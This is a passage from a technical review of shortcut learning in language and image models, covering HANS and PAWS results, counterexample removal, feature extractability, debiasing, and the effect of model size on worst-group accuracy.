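To see why, they looked separately at non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs, which measures how badly the model fits them, fell more slowly than the average and took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. On held-out pairs of the same kind, accuracy levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs. This makes sense if the common pairs dominate each update at first. Once the model gets nearly all of those right, they contribute little to the loss, and the rare pairs it still gets wrong account for more of each update.

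If this is correct, researchers who stop training once ordinary accuracy levels off may be stopping too early. Tu and colleagues therefore want a different way to choose which version of a model to keep. They found no sign that the extra epochs reduced ordinary accuracy.

Later results make the benefit look much smaller. Rajaee and colleagues compared complete runs of 3 and 20 epochs. BERT's HANS score rose from 63.9% to 65.8%, and RoBERTa's fell from 73.3% to 73.0%. Both differences are well within the variation between runs. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got 62.9% from BERT after three epochs, about the same as the 62.5% Tu and colleagues got after twenty. The original evidence for a large benefit included a comparison with the 53.8% McCoy and colleagues reported, but that figure came from a single run of a model whose HANS score varies widely between runs.

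The rise within a run could still be real. Many training recipes gradually shrink the updates over the planned length of the run. A model three epochs into a 20-epoch run would then still be changing a lot, while a model at the end of a three-epoch run would have settled. Either way, fine-tuning for 20 epochs doesn't seem to reliably reduce reliance on the shortcut.

### Training on related tasks at the same time

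Writing more counterexamples is the obvious remedy, but someone must first know the shortcut. Tu and colleagues instead tried multi-task training, in which one model learns several datasets at once, with a separate final layer for each. For the HANS test, they combined MultiNLI with QQP, 60,000 PAWS pairs and SNLI, an older entailment collection of 549,000 pairs. For the PAWS test, they combined QQP with MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS.

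| Model | Test | One task | Several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa base | HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT base | PAWS | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa base | PAWS | 42.6% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by a point or less. Both models gained about nine or ten points on PAWS and also improved on a second version of PAWS made from Wikipedia sentences. On HANS, only BERT base improved. Both RoBERTa models scored slightly lower with multi-task training, with RoBERTa large falling from 77.1% to 75.7%. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may already be learning as much as it can from MultiNLI's counterexamples.

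BERT's improvement on HANS came almost entirely from the overlap pairs, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. On the subsequence pairs, accuracy went from 52.7% to 53.1%. The overall gain is also less certain than the gain on PAWS. Tu and colleagues give the standard deviation of BERT's single-task score as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. If the larger figure is correct, the gain would not reach the significance level they report.

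Among the extra datasets, the ordinary data seem to have mattered more than the challenge data. Leaving out MultiNLI lowered PAWS accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas leaving out HANS, which could have taught the model directly not to rely on word overlap, lowered it by only 0.6.

They then repeated the removal test on the multi-task BERT. With all the data in place, it scored 45.9% on PAWS.

| What they removed | PAWS accuracy |
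|---|---|
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2% |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3% |
| 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random pairs from MultiNLI | 45.0% |

Removing 228 of 364,000 QQP pairs eliminated nearly four-fifths of the gain from multi-task training, while accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stayed at 91.3%. The extra tasks evidently helped BERT mainly by letting it learn more from counterexamples in the task's own data. Tu and colleagues think pretraining helps in the same way.

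### A second round on forgotten examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues raised BERT's HANS score by almost eight points with a second round of fine-tuning, which also doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. BERT trains for three epochs on all the data, then for three more on only the "forgettable" examples, which a weak model either never learned or learned and then forgot during five epochs of training.

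In MultiNLI as a whole, the sentences in entailed pairs share more words than those in other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs they share fewer, so the second round favours examples that go against the shortcut.

The method worked even better on PAWS, where BERT's score rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, though its score on QQP fell by about two points. The method also helped larger models. The large version of XLNet, another pretrained model, rose from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS and from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS.

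The forgettable examples aren't enough by themselves. When BERT trained on only those 63,390 MultiNLI pairs, it scored 55.4% on HANS and 68.2% on MultiNLI. Training on the same number of random pairs gave 51.8% and 79.9%. The method did not help on several other difficult entailment tests that target different weaknesses.

Rajaee and colleagues questioned whether counterexamples explain the benefit of the second round at all. They removed the non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the forgettable set and repeated the second round, and the results hardly changed. The results also hardly changed when they removed every non-entailed pair with more than 80% overlap. They see this as at odds with the standard account, in which such pairs produce most of the benefit.

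But their models had already seen all of MultiNLI, including the counterexamples, in the first round. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to see those pairs again, not that it never needs them. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also found that BERT could already distinguish the two kinds of HANS pair to some extent after ordinary fine-tuning, but only if they required extremely high confidence before counting its answer as "entailment". After the second round, the usual cut-off of 50% worked best. The second round may therefore have mostly made BERT less likely to answer "entailment", and a wide range of examples could do that.

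### Other explanations for the removal result

The main removal test has a weakness. If Tu and colleagues deleted about 25,000 pairs, the great majority were not strict counterexamples, because only 727 non-entailed pairs have full overlap. Many of the rest must have been near-copies in which one changed word rules out entailment, such as "men" in the premise and "women" in the hypothesis. These pairs train a model to distinguish sentences that differ by a single word, and random deletion removes few of them. Deleting them also makes the shortcut more reliable, since almost all the remaining high-overlap pairs are entailed.

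BERT normally handles near-copies well. When Rajaee and colleagues tested models trained on MultiNLI on SNLI pairs, BERT got 83.0% of non-entailed pairs right when the overlap was between 80% and 100%, but only 13.3% at full overlap. A model that fails after losing 25,000 pairs may therefore have become worse at the task itself, besides losing its few counterexamples to the shortcut.

The test with 228 QQP pairs doesn't have this problem. A model can't learn much about paraphrase in general from so few pairs, and removing them didn't lower ordinary accuracy. But the test covered only multi-task training and one model.

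Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, ran a larger removal test on RoBERTa large without specifying any shortcut in advance. They grouped training examples that a fine-tuned model represents similarly, and treated an example as a counterexample if its label differed from the most common one in its group. They removed the counterexamples from the training data, leaving 79% of MultiNLI and 82% of QQP, and tested on held-out counterexamples.

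| Training data | MultiNLI, all test pairs | MultiNLI, counterexamples | QQP, all test pairs | QQP, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90.4% | 71.9% | 92.0% | 73.5% |
| Random subset of the same size | 90.3% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 71.8% |
| Counterexamples removed | 88.4% | 50.5% | 88.3% | 31.3% |

Accuracy on all test pairs fell by two points on MultiNLI and nearly four on QQP. This need not reflect a loss of general ability, because the ordinary test data also contain counterexamples. If they make up about a fifth of the test pairs, as they do of the training pairs, the errors on them are more than enough to explain the whole drop. This supports Tu and colleagues' account, with a stronger model and a broader definition of a counterexample. When Reif and Schwartz put some of the removed examples back, a small number helped a lot, but further gains required far more examples.

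The results may partly reflect a general improvement in accuracy that extends to rare pairs. From BERT base to RoBERTa large, accuracy rises on both MultiNLI and HANS. But ordinary accuracy can't fully explain the results. On QQP, pretraining raised BERT's ordinary accuracy by almost eight points while its accuracy on PAWS fell. Among the hundred runs of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen compared, accuracy on MultiNLI was nearly constant while accuracy on HANS varied widely.

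A fairer test would compare models with and without pretraining at the same ordinary accuracy. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' control runs allow a rough version of this comparison. BERT fine-tuned on 46,740 random MultiNLI pairs scored 78.8% on MultiNLI and 51.3% on HANS. ESIM, with no pretraining but all of the training data, scored 78.1% and 49.1%. Pretraining therefore gave almost no advantage on HANS when ordinary accuracy was about equal.

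That isn't decisive, because BERT had seen only an eighth of the data, with about 90 counterexamples by the higher count. It may have done badly because that was too few, as Tu and colleagues would predict. It also made fewer updates on the smaller dataset. BERT scored 51.8% on HANS after training on a random 63,390 pairs, containing perhaps 120 counterexamples, and 63.1% after training on all of MultiNLI. "A few" therefore seems to mean several hundred natural counterexamples before BERT improves noticeably on HANS. Even then, it still gets most of the pairs wrong where the shortcut fails.

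The advantage of more pretraining also looks smaller on sentences that people wrote. RoBERTa base beat BERT base by 19 points on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails (48.2% to 29.3%), but Rajaee and colleagues found a lead of only four points on SNLI's non-entailed pairs with full overlap (17.6% to 13.3%). RoBERTa had a bigger lead on entailed pairs with some overlap but less than 20% (68.6% to 55.5%). Both models make errors on these pairs because they tend to answer "no entailment" when few words match, and BERT does so more often. HANS can't be used to measure this error, since every pair in it has full overlap.

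## 2020 to 2021: Pretraining changes which feature is preferred

MultiNLI is poorly suited to testing which feature a model relies on when the training data has no counterexamples, because the counterexamples in MultiNLI are hard to count and to remove cleanly. Two groups instead generated training sentences from templates, so they could set the number of counterexamples, starting from zero. Both found that a pretrained model sometimes relies on the intended feature even with no counterexamples. Whether it does depends on the amount of pretraining text and on which two features are competing.

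### Twenty ambiguous tasks

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MSGS, 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features.

The linguistic features are whether the main verb ends in "-ing", whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", whether it has an adjective, and whether it is built like "Sue is eager to sleep", where "eager" describes Sue, rather than "Sue is likely to sleep", where "likely" describes the possibility that she will sleep. The surface features are whether the sentence contains "the", whether it starts with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether it is longer than a certain number of words, and whether it is in title case.

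The surface feature plays the part of the shortcut and the linguistic feature is the intended one. They always agree in the ambiguous training data and always disagree in the test data. Here is one of the tasks:

| Used for | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
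| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

The test sentences come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising the ones it trained on.

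The researchers measure preference with a linguistic bias score, the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the correct labels on the test data. A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, one that always follows the surface feature scores −1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. If a model is equally accurate on both classes, the score is twice its accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and 10% gives −0.8.

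They fine-tuned each model in three ways:

1. In the control runs, the labels depended on a single feature with no competitor, to check that the model could learn it.
2. In the ambiguous runs, both features predicted the label perfectly.
3. In the remaining runs, counterexamples replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training data, which is 10, 30 or 100 sentences out of 10,000.

The counterexamples included sentences with only the linguistic feature as well as sentences with only the surface feature.

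The researchers pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They compared these with the public RoBERTa base, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total.

### How much pretraining the preference takes

The more text a model had read, the fewer counterexamples it needed before it switched to the linguistic feature:

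| Words of pretraining | Preference with no counterexamples | Counterexamples per 10,000 sentences at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Switch incomplete even at 100 |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Mixed | Already partway through the switch at 0 |

Results for individual tasks varied a lot around these overall patterns. Even without counterexamples, most of the models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length, so being superficial isn't enough to make a feature preferred. Title case was much harder to overcome. When the alternative was irregular verbs, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to learn the verb rule reliably, while RoBERTa base needed only 10. The models pretrained on 1 million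 words eventually stopped following title case but never learned the verb rule, much like Jha and colleagues' small network.

The preference changed most clearly when the shortcut was the presence of "the". RoBERTa base usually followed the linguistic feature even though "the" predicted the label perfectly, and none of the other models did this.

Pretraining can change which feature a model prefers, as well as how many counterexamples it needs. But the evidence for a change in preference comes from a single pretrained model, RoBERTa base. It was trained on about thirty times as much text as the next model, including news stories and web pages that were not in the other models' training data. No model was trained on an amount in between, so it is unclear how much text the change requires, or whether the variety of the text matters more than the amount. The comparison between 10 million, 100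 million and 1 billion words is better controlled, because those models were the same size and were trained on the same kinds of text. All of them preferred the surface feature when there were no counterexamples.

The preference also doesn't carry over to every task. RoBERTa base still misclassifies about half of the HANS pairs in which word overlap is misleading. Warstadt and colleagues expect a preference for entailment to take more pretraining than a preference for a verb ending, because entailment depends on a mixture of grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world.

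### Being able to learn a feature and preferring it

In the control runs, nearly all the models did almost perfectly on every feature except adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. Even a model pretrained on very little text could therefore learn to find the main verb and check its ending, but when it could use either feature, it relied on the word "the" instead.

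Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic features from a few million words of pretraining data, but needs billions to learn to prefer them. This would explain why BERT could apparently find the subject of a verb and still get subject-object swaps wrong.

The control runs may exaggerate the gap, though, because a model can pass a control even if the feature is hard for it to learn. Each control provides thousands of clearly labelled sentences, and fine-tuning can change every weight. Suppose that a lightly pretrained model needs 3,000 examples to learn the verb rule and a heavily pretrained one needs 50, while both can learn to spot "the" from 20. Both would pass the control, but the lightly pretrained model would be much more likely to rely on "the". Pretraining would then appear to teach models which features matter, when part of its effect was to make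 the verb rule easier to learn. To separate these effects, researchers need to measure how easily a model learns each feature.

### Description length

Lovering and colleagues call this ease extractability and measure it with prequential description length. Imagine that two people have the same list of sentences, but only one of them knows the labels and has to send them to the other using as few bits as possible. They proceed in blocks:

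1. The sender transmits the labels of the first block without any help. With two possible labels, this costs one bit per sentence.
2. Both people train the same classifier on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the classifier's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident wrong ones are expensive.
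4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has all the labels.

The description length is the total number of bits. If the first block has *n*₁ sentences, there are *K* possible labels, and the sum runs over the remaining blocks, then:

description length = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*(labels in block *i*, given its sentences and a classifier trained on all earlier blocks)

The following calculation uses invented probabilities for 16 sentences with two possible labels. For simplicity, the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

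| Block | Sentences | Easy feature: probability of the right label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of the right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No classifier yet | 2.00 | No classifier yet | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 95% | 0.30 | 60% | 2.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 0.12 | 75% | 3.32 |
| Total | 16 | | 3.06 | | 10.27 |

Both classifiers might reach 99% accuracy with enough data, but the easy feature has a much shorter description because the classifier picks it up sooner. Lovering and colleagues train the whole model at each step, not just a final layer, so the measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning would find the feature. (It is the cost of detecting one feature, not of a complete solution to the task.)

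What should matter in a competition is how the two features compare:

relative extractability = description length of the shortcut ÷ description length of the intended feature

A value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to learn. If the shortcut is the easy feature in the example and the intended feature is the hard one, the value is 3.06 ÷ 10.27, or about 0.3.

### Testing the measure on sequences of numbers

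Lovering and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model needs fewer counterexamples when the intended feature is relatively easy to extract. They started with a small network without pretraining, using number sequences like those of Jha and colleagues, again with the number 2 as the shortcut. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the 200,000 training examples with sequences that had the shortcut but not the intended feature.

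| Intended feature | Description length of the shortcut (thousands of bits) | Description length of the intended feature (thousands of bits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

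When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When it had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept failing even when counterexamples made up much of the data.

The exact values for the hard features don't mean much. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier takes 200,000 bits, so a description length of nearly 400,000 means that using the classifiers nearly doubled the number of bits. They had overfitted the small early blocks and made confident mistakes on the ones that followed. The ratios of 0.001 and 0.002 show only that these features were far harder to learn than the shortcut.

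### Twenty pairs of features in English

The main experiment used pretrained language models and a different task, deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers built 20 datasets around three rules of English grammar, each with a shortcut that went along with the "grammatical" label. In one dataset, the intended feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular:

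- "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, and both features are present.
- "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is ungrammatical, but the shortcut is still there. This is a counterexample.

Another dataset uses the rule that words like "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negation that applies to them. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because its "not" doesn't apply to "ever". The shortcut is to accept any sentence with a negation word.

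Each dataset started with 2,000 training sentences in which the two features always agreed. The researchers then introduced counterexamples at rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training sentences. For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model got an F-score above 0.99. (The F-score is high only if the model finds nearly all the grammatical sentences and accepts hardly any others.)

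They then calculated the rank correlation between this rate and extractability across the 20 datasets. A negative number in the second column means models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was relatively easy to extract.

| Model | Relative extractability | Description length of the intended feature alone | Description length of the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
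| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

For some of the 20 pairs, the models learned the right rule without counterexamples, even though the shortcut fitted the training data perfectly. This happened when the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut. The result agrees with what Warstadt and colleagues found for RoBERTa base and the word "the", and it holds for several models with different designs.

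The four models in the table eventually learned all 20 tasks. An older recurrent network, whose only pretrained part was its word vectors, learned only 11. Its correlation of −0.58 also disappeared when the researchers used a similar measure of extractability based on validation loss, while the other four models still had correlations between −0.56 and −0.81.

### Why the correlation isn't proof

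Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured extractability. They usually couldn't write sentences with only the intended feature, so they measured its description length by training models to distinguish counterexamples from sentences with both features. A model has to make the same distinction to reach a high F-score, so if it is slow to learn in one setting, it would plausibly be slow to learn in the other.

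This overlap probably doesn't explain the result, because the description length of the intended feature would then be a good predictor by itself. It is a poor one, especially for RoBERTa and GPT-2. For those two models, the description length of the shortcut predicts nearly as well as the ratio. The 20 tasks seem to have differed mainly in how easy their shortcuts were to extract.

Pretraining may make shortcuts easier to learn, as well as intended features. A model trained on billions of words will be quicker to recognise both an intended feature, such as the subject of a verb, and a shortcut, such as a negation word. Pretraining should reduce reliance on the shortcut only if it helps the model learn the intended feature more than the shortcut.

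Lovering and colleagues leave open whether extractability causes a model to use a feature. They propose testing this by first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, that makes a grammatical feature easier to extract. If extractability is the cause, the model should then need fewer counterexamples. Their correlations compare tasks, not amounts of pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues varied the pretraining but didn't measure description lengths. Neither experiment tested the full explanation that the two suggest together, which is that pretraining changes a model's preferences by making intended features easier to extract.

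### Reinforcement learning

The models discussed so far learned from labelled examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues asked whether the same pattern appears when a model learns from rewards, as many language models do in the last stage of training.

GPT-2 was fine-tuned to continue film reviews. A second model rewarded it for a positive continuation if the prompt had the intended feature, and for a negative one if it didn't. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The intended feature was a high rating, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating.

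| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed for high reward on counterexample prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Prompt begins with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Prompt begins with "-" | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0% |

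Two other tasks with relative extractabilities above 1 also needed no counterexamples. The order of the tasks matches what Lovering and colleagues would predict, and swapping the intended feature and the shortcut alone moved a task from the top of the table to the bottom.

However, the 50% in the first row is misleading. With that many counterexamples, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues think the model had learned to write something negative whatever the prompt, which earns a high reward on every counterexample. HANS avoids the same problem by including pairs where "entailment" is the right answer.

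Results were also mixed on prompts with only the intended feature. More counterexamples helped in the rating task but not in most of the others, so the model had often stopped relying on the shortcut but had not learned what the reward depended on. The main experiment used only six tasks, all with artificial prefixes, and a second experiment on toxic text used four more. The researchers also left out runs in which GPT-2 failed to get a high reward on prompts with neither feature. They consider this normal practice, but it means the results describe only the runs where training broadly worked.

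### What the pretraining text contributes

None of this explains what a model learns from ordinary text that lets it need fewer examples. The distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics, is that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. A model that predicts missing words could learn from their contexts that "tasty" and "delicious" are close in meaning, then apply what it learns about one word in fine-tuning to the other.

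Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with an invented language in which every meaning has two words. They generated sentences from two sources with different patterns of meanings. In one version of the pretraining text, both words for a meaning could appear in sentences from either source. In the other, each word appeared in only one source, so the contexts of two synonyms did not show that they shared a meaning. They pretrained a model on each version and fine-tuned both on a task that depended only on the meanings.

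The model whose pretraining text revealed the synonyms learned the task from fewer examples. Chiang and Yogatama conclude that the contexts of words can largely explain why pretrained models learn from less data, at least in this simple language. Simpler pretrained word vectors, which encode the same information about synonyms, also helped but less consistently, so something else about pretraining seems to contribute.

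The results were different when the researchers tested generalization by fine-tuning models on one pattern of meanings and evaluating them on another. They relate this change to shortcuts in real training data. Both pretrained models did better than a model trained from scratch, but the one that could have learned the synonyms did no better than the one that couldn't, so pretraining helped for some reason other than learning synonyms.

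They found little sign of the synonym effect in real data either. They replaced words and phrases in MultiNLI pairs and film-review sentences with paraphrases, then tested whether the fine-tuned BERT's answer changed more when the pretrained BERT treated the original and the paraphrase more differently. It should if fine-tuned models generalize by using synonyms they learned in pretraining, but the correlation was below 0.15 throughout. The test judged meaning only by BERT's predictions for a single neighbouring word, and it ignored every relation other than similarity of meaning. Still, the result suggests that learning from fewer examples and generalizing past a shortcut have partly different causes.

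### A model can rely on a shortcut less and represent it more clearly

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found that when BERT models were fine-tuned to rely less on a shortcut, information about the shortcut became more accessible in the models. This is unexpected if models prefer features that are easy to extract. The debiasing methods it studied, like those from 2019, use a weak model to shift weight away from examples that fit the shortcut.

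They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal representation of a sentence pair whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They report compression, the number of bits needed without a classifier divided by the description length. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract. In the invented calculation above, the easy feature has a compression of 16 ÷ 3.06, or 5.2, and the hard one 1.6.

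| BERT model | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy on HANS overlap pairs where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | Not tested |
| Pretrained, before fine-tuning | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned with eight debiasing methods | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53.2% to 75.3% |

All eight methods made the model rely on overlap less and made overlap easier to extract. Strengthening one method made overlap even easier to extract. Most of the methods had the same effect on SNLI, but two made overlap slightly harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

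This makes sense if the model has to detect that the words match in order to make more cautious predictions for such pairs. It also doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning to predict what a model would learn, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov measured it after training had changed the representations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the compression for overlap from 1.9 to 3.2 and made eight of nine general linguistic properties harder to extract. High extractability in a fine-tuned model therefore doesn't show that the model relies on the feature.

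The first two rows also show that word overlap was easier to extract from the pretrained BERT than from the same network with random weights, so pretraining may help models use shortcuts too.

### Newer models

More recent experiments, mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from 2025, compared many more features. The researchers chose 37 properties of a passage, such as its language or whether it contains a lie, and formed 663 pairs from them. For each pair, they fine-tuned the model on passages where the two properties always went together, then tested it on passages where they didn't. For example, after learning to separate Spanish code from English prose, the model sorted passages by language rather than by whether they were code.

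They could then give each feature a number for its strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature wins. These differences predicted the winner correctly 92.4% of the time for pairs left out of the calculation. The strongest features included those that run through a whole passage, such as its language. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

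The researchers also calculated strengths for linear probes, which read the model's internal activations without changing its weights. These strengths were even better at predicting which feature a probe would prefer, but they predicted fine-tuning results poorly. The rank correlation between probe and fine-tuning strengths was 0.63, and the biggest disagreements involved safety-related behaviours and marks planted in the text. Activations from just before the model answered were more predictive than an average over the passage. A probe on a frozen model therefore cannot replace the measure Lovering and colleagues used, which trains the whole model.

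A single number per feature can't fully explain which feature the model prefers either. The model learned to go by mood when the cheerful passages were also the confident ones, but by confidence when the cheerful passages were the hesitant ones.

Counterexamples helped here too, and their number mattered rather than their share of the training data. If that holds more widely, the percentages in the earlier experiments don't transfer directly to larger datasets. A rate of 0.1% meant ten sentences for Warstadt and colleagues. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, it meant two sentences for the language models and 200 sequences for the small network.

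These newer results are less certain than the others. An AI system did most of the work, and the person who designed the experiments thinks the overall picture is probably right but that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong.

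## From 2020: Whether larger models rely on shortcuts less

The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the base versions on HANS, which suggests that bigger models are less likely to rely on a shortcut. Also in 2020, Sagawa and colleagues got the opposite result with images. When they gave rare groups extra weight in training, their large models did much worse on those groups than their best small ones. Later studies mostly used ordinary training, under which larger models usually did no worse than smaller ones and sometimes did better, as long as they were pretrained.

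### Memorising the exceptions

The first of the two tasks was Waterbirds, where the shortcut was the background. The second used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model had to decide whether the person in each photograph had blond hair, and the shortcut was gender, because few of the blond people in CelebA are men.

They trained the models with reweighting, which makes every group count equally however few examples it has:

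weight of an example = 1 ÷ its group's share of the training data

The 56 waterbirds on land, among 4,795 training images, therefore get a weight of about 86 each.

For CelebA, the researchers varied the width of a ten-layer image network. For Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a pretrained network with fixed weights, then trained a classifier on random combinations of its outputs. They varied the size of this model by using between 1 and 10,000 combinations. They also ran a simulation, described below. The table gives worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

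| Data | Best small model | Models large enough to fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% |

The large models had lower average error on all three, so average accuracy would have hidden the problem.

A small model can't memorise every example. If it relies on the background, it misclassifies the waterbirds on land, and reweighting makes those mistakes add more to the training loss. It can lower that loss by learning a rule that works in every group. A large model can keep the background rule and memorise the 56 exceptions, for instance by using incidental details of each picture. This brings its training error to zero, but those details don't help it classify new pictures of waterbirds on land.

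The simulation was meant to show why a large model relies on the shortcut when it could also fit the training data by using the intended feature and memorising the points that feature gets wrong. Each of the 3,000 training points had 100 numbers carrying the intended feature and 100 carrying the shortcut. The shortcut agreed with the label for 90% of the points, and its numbers were much less noisy than the intended feature's.

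By a rough count, a model in this design has fewer points to memorise if it uses the shortcut than if it uses the intended feature. With only the shortcut, it must memorise the 300 exceptions. With only the intended feature, it must memorise about 480 points, because noise still gives the wrong label for about 16% of the points even after the model averages that feature's 100 numbers.

When the researchers replaced the shortcut with pure noise, the best model was a large one. Large models also did best when the shortcut matched the label only half the time, so that a model relying on it would have had to memorise 1,500 exceptions.

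Sagawa and colleagues then proved a version of this for a linear model with many extra noise inputs, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With *a*, *b* and *c* as constants for a given amount of noise:

smallest shortcut solution ≤ *a* + *b* × number of exceptions

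smallest intended-feature solution ≥ *c* × number of training examples

If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut solution is smaller, and a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group. A reweighted model with no noise inputs can misclassify less than a quarter.

The proof assumes that the shortcut holds for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a far stronger correlation than in Waterbirds. It also assumes that the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut. A bird's shape may not be noisy, only harder to compute than the background colour. The researchers acknowledge this and leave that case to future work.

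The theory also explains why reweighting stops working. Once a linear model can fit every example, changing the weights on the examples no longer affects which solution training reaches, though removing examples does. When the researchers cut every CelebA group down to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the data, but a large model trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%. This was ten points lower than the best small model with reweighting, at about the same average error. With balanced groups, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group.

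### Ordinary training

Reweighting requires someone to know the shortcut and label the groups, so most fine-tuning doesn't use it. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training. Worst-group error was high at every model size, staying above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, while average error fell below 5% for the largest models.

The result that large models rely on shortcuts more than small ones therefore applies to training with reweighting, not to training in general. Reweighting pushed small models strongly away from the shortcut, but large models could memorise training examples instead. Without reweighting, there was little to push small models away from the shortcut either. The Waterbirds figures fit this account, since the large models' worst-group error was nearly the same with reweighting (42% at best) as without it (44%).

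In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary training on a much wider range of models. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks from three families, ResNet, VGG and MobileNet, including ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They also varied the depth and width of BERT, and trained ResNets and BERTs of different sizes from random weights. Training continued until the models fitted nearly all the training data.

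| Task | Shortcut | Smallest group in training | Larger pretrained models | Larger models from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 56 of 4,795 | Better | No clear change |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | No clear change | No clear change |
| CelebA, lipstick | Earrings | 4,516 of 162,770 | No clear change | No clear change |
| MultiNLI | Negation in the second sentence | 1,483 of 205,357 | Better | No clear change |

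On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer ResNet with a 152-layer one reduced worst-group error by about 18%. Pretrained models also did better than models trained from scratch, for which extra size made almost no difference. The benefit of size therefore seems to depend on pretraining, perhaps because a larger network learns more from the pretraining data.

This is compatible with the memorisation account. If a larger pretrained network recognises birds more reliably, it has fewer training examples left to memorise when it uses the intended rule, and the shortcut loses some of its advantage. In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the pretrained part of the model never changed, so a larger model could combine the same features in more ways but had no better features. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

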